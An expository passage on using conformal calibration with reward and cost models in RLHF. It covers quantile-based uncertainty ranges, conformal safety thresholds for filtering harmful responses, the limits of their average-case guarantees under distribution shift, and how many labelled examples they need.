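Conformal calibration uses labelled examples to turn a model's scores into limits with a known error rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) applies it to reward scores. Its reward model predicts several quantiles of the reward and uses them to give each response a median and a range. The calibration guarantees how often the true value falls in the range, and training uses the width of the range as a measure of uncertainty. This method uses a single model in place of an ensemble, which the paper considers too resource-intensive for large language models during training.

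The same idea could set a safety threshold. Suppose people have identified 99 harmful responses, and a trainer accepts a new response only if the cost model scores it below the fifth-lowest score among them. If a new harmful response comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking, so the chance that it passes is at most 5%. This holds however inaccurate the cost model is. But a poor cost model can lead to a very low threshold, which rejects many harmless responses and makes more prompts infeasible.

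Unlike the guarantees of HC-RLHF and RAD, this one concerns harm as people judge it, but it is still an average over prompts. If 5% of harmful responses pass, they could all be answers to the same kind of request. The calibration must use harmful responses, because a guarantee that the true cost stays below its upper limit for 95% of all responses could hold even if 5% of responses were harmful and all of those exceeded their limits.

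The guarantee also depends on new responses resembling the labelled ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* warns that its calibration may be less accurate when users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts. Training and best-of-N sampling create a similar mismatch even on the same prompts, because they favour high-reward responses among those that pass. A trainer would therefore have to calibrate on responses from the final policy, after any selection, and recalibrate whenever the policy changed.

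Labelling enough examples may be difficult. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a limit on an ensemble's errors using 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, where an exact check gives the true result. The estimated variance of the error was about 0.017, but the allowance for the small sample was about 0.61, so the certificate, though valid, was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs. Conformal thresholds need far fewer examples for a guarantee that holds on average. Setting a separate 5% threshold for each kind of request would still take at least 19 labelled harmful responses of that kind, and a 0.1% threshold would take at least 999.
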